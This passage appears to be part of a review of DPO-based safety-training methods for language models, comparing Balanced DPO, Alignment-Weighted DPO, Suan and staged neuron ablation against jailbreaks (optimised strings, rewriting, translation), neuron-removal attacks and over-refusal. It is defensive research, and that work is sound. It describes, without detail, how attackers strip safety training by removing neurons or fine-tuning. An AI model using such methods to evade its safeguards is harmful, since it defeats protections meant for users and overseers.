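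To test whether this imbalance does harm, they ran ordinary DPO separately on the more balanced and less balanced halves of their data. The less balanced half produced larger margins but slightly less safe models. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.3 points on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plain harmful requests, and 4 points (eight prompts) on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

Balanced DPO multiplies each response's log-probability ratio in the loss by a weight. If I_c and I_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the weights are

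λ_c = 2·I_r^1.5 / (I_c^1.5 + I_r^1.5) and λ_r = 2·I_c^1.5 / (I_c^1.5 + I_r^1.5)

If the refusal scores 0.4 and the harmful response 0.2, their weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO. Because the weights are unequal, the log Z(x) terms no longer cancel, so the derivation that links DPO to a reward no longer applies to Balanced DPO.

For a typical harmful request, this correction contradicts Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis. They want a stronger push towards the refusal, whereas Balanced DPO weakens that push and strengthens the push away from the harmful response. Each method did better than DPO in its own tests, so neither explanation can be complete.

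The published results are safety rates. The table converts them to the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model and training | Plain requests | Optimised strings from another model | Automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, original | 19.5 | 2.6 | 42 |
| DPO | 16.0 | 6.5 | 24 |
| Balanced DPO | 8.0 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.9 | 23.0 | 68 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 34.8 | 28 |
| Balanced DPO | 26.5 | 18.2 | 20 |
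| Vicuna-7B, original | 32.5 | 24.7 | 56 |
| DPO | 21.2 | 9.5 | 44 |
| Balanced DPO | 14.4 | 9.1 | 42 |

DPO made all three models more resistant to attacks that automatically rewrite requests. Balanced DPO improved on this by only one to four of the 50 requests per model, which could be chance. Against attacks that use optimised strings, DPO made two of the three models less safe, and Balanced DPO reversed the damage. The attackers did not know about Balanced DPO.

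Re-ranking could not have helped with the harmful requests, because every pair already ranked a safe response above an unsafe one. SafeDPO, which keeps that order and enlarges the updates, did worse than DPO against the strings on Mistral-7B (53.3%) and Vicuna-7B (20.8%). Sampling might have helped, because two responses written by the model itself might be more alike in predictability than the stored pairs, which came from other models, but nobody has tested this.

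Accuracy on school mathematics and factual questions hardly changed. The study used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so it says nothing about over-refusal.

### Separate weights for the reasoning and the answer

Hu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. They first fine-tuned base models on 20,000 examples, 4,000 of them about safety, with reasoning supplied by GPT-4o. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the answer disagreed, with either sound reasoning leading to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning leading to a safe one.

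Alignment-Weighted DPO uses RS-DPO's sampling procedure. The fine-tuned model writes five responses to each jailbreak prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ by more than 0.5. The method computes separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer, and weights each loss by how much the pair's scores differ on that part. If the reasoning scores differ by 0.2 and the answer scores by 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

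As printed, the formula can give a negative weight when one response has the safer answer and the other has the safer reasoning. If the chosen response's answer is safer by 0.8 but its reasoning is more harmful by 0.2, the reasoning gets a weight of −0.33. This reverses the preference for the reasoning, which is a form of re-ranking within a response. But a DPO loss with a negative weight has no minimum, so training would keep lowering it indefinitely.

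The evaluation rewrote 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and translation. All the rewrites are fixed and don't change based on the model's output. The table shows average ASR in per cent.

| Model | Safety fine-tuning | Then DPO on stored pairs | Reasoning fine-tuning | Then weighted DPO, own pairs | Then weighted DPO, Llama-2's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
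| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Ordinary DPO did well here. Its main weakness was translated requests, which succeeded 26.4% of the time against Llama-2-7B and 13.4% against Mistral-7B, compared with 4.1% and 1.7% for the weighted method. But the DPO models had different initial fine-tuning and preference pairs from the weighted models, so the table can't isolate the effect of the weights. In the only comparison that used the same data, with Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted loss did better on both safety and general knowledge.

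The last two columns give direct evidence about sampling because only the source of the pairs differs between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were two to three times as easy to attack after training on Llama-2-7B's pairs as after training on their own. For Llama-3.2-3B, the difference may come from the learning rate, since its own pairs also gave 1.9% at the lower rate that Hu and colleagues used for the other models. Both Llama-3 models did worse with borrowed pairs than with ordinary DPO on stored pairs, so the source of the data appears to matter at least as much as the weights.

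Hu and colleagues also report that DPO lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU to 41.45%, while the weighted method kept it at 54.7%. Mistral's DPO row has the same average and standard deviation as Llama-2-7B's, so one row was probably copied from the other. Each method scored higher on one of the two Llama-3 models, by about two points or less.

Hu and colleagues report that the models stayed safe under an attack that targeted the repair by trying to make them skip their reasoning. The main results include no test of over-refusal, which is a notable gap because the preference pairs came only from harmful prompts, even though the source dataset also has harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and are meant to prevent over-refusal.

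### Suan and the cost of refusing too much

*Suan* changes the loss to reduce over-refusal. Its preference term is

−log σ(log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x) + 1)

Unlike the DPO margin, this term compares the policy's actual probabilities, so it stops widening the gap between the two responses once the policy clearly favours the chosen one. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, pulls both probabilities back towards the reference model's to limit likelihood displacement.

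Comparing actual probabilities avoids the problem in the Manacá experiments, where margins grew while refusals stayed practically impossible. But a response's total probability also falls as it gets longer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal only 10% of the time. Later tokens have a probability of 0.8 each in a 20-token refusal and 0.9 each in a 200-token set of instructions. The complete refusal is still about two million times as probable as the complete instructions, so Suan would hardly train on the pair, even though the model usually complies.

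The researchers trained eight base models on stored pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The figures are percentages averaged over the eight models, with the four sets of harmful requests combined.

| Training | ASR, plain requests | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 54.6 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 57.7 |

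DPO was safer than Suan in 31 of the 32 comparisons, but it refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts on one benchmark and nearly a third on the other. Suan avoids most of those refusals but scores about six points lower on safety. The researchers left jailbreaks to future work, so the results don't show whether this less cautious model is easier to attack.

Better data might achieve much the same. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko added pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a stock refusal. After ordinary DPO with these pairs, Gemma-2-2B refused only 7% of XSTest's safe prompts. The comparison is loose, because some of the added prompts came from XSTest and the model had already been through safety training. A fairer test would add such pairs to Suan's DPO baseline.

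### Making refusals depend on more of the network

The fourth explanation concerns attackers who can edit the model. Earlier work found that switching off between 1% and 5% of a model's neurons can remove most of its safety training while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko therefore try to make refusals depend on more of the network.

One proposed repair is to find the neurons that respond most differently to matched harmful and harmless prompts, then switch them off in stages during ordinary DPO, starting with the most important, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. All the neurons are switched back on at the end.

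The training data were 1,000 stored pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 pairs for harmless prompts. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B under an attack that searches the trained model for such neurons again and removes them over five rounds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average for the most harmful answer to each of 313 requests.

| Training | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 |
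| Weighted dual-objective | 0.62 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.52 |
| DPO with random neurons off | 0.50 |
| DPO with all safety neurons off from the start | 0.38 |
| DPO with safety neurons switched off in stages | 0.23 |

The cause of the improvement is clearer for this repair than for the other four. Ordinary DPO and the full method used the same preference pairs and loss, so the drop from 0.52 to 0.23 comes from switching off the neurons. The improvement required neither better sampling nor a different loss. Ordinary DPO also did better than Zhao and colleagues' repaired loss, although the two used different data.

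The method also reduced the average success rate of ten SORRY-Bench rewriting attacks from 41.6% to 13.2% for Gemma-2-2B and from 48.3% to 17.8% for Llama-3-8B. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not run these attacks on the model trained with ordinary DPO. DPO greatly reduced the success of similar attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests, so it may account for much of this gain too.

Over-refusal rose from 2% to 4% for Gemma-2-2B and stayed level or fell for the other three models. Most general-ability scores changed by less than four points. The paper says ordinary DPO refuses slightly fewer harmless prompts than the full method, but its table shows DPO refusing more (7% versus 4%), a difference too small to matter on 100 prompts.

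Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested an attacker who knows of the defence and removes neurons for 15 rounds instead of five. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.27 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.11 to 0.25 for Llama-3-8B, well below the undefended models' 0.71 and 0.81. The study didn't test a new attack designed to beat the defence. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning the model to comply, which someone with the weights could do. Zhao and colleagues made their compliant copies with only 110 examples.
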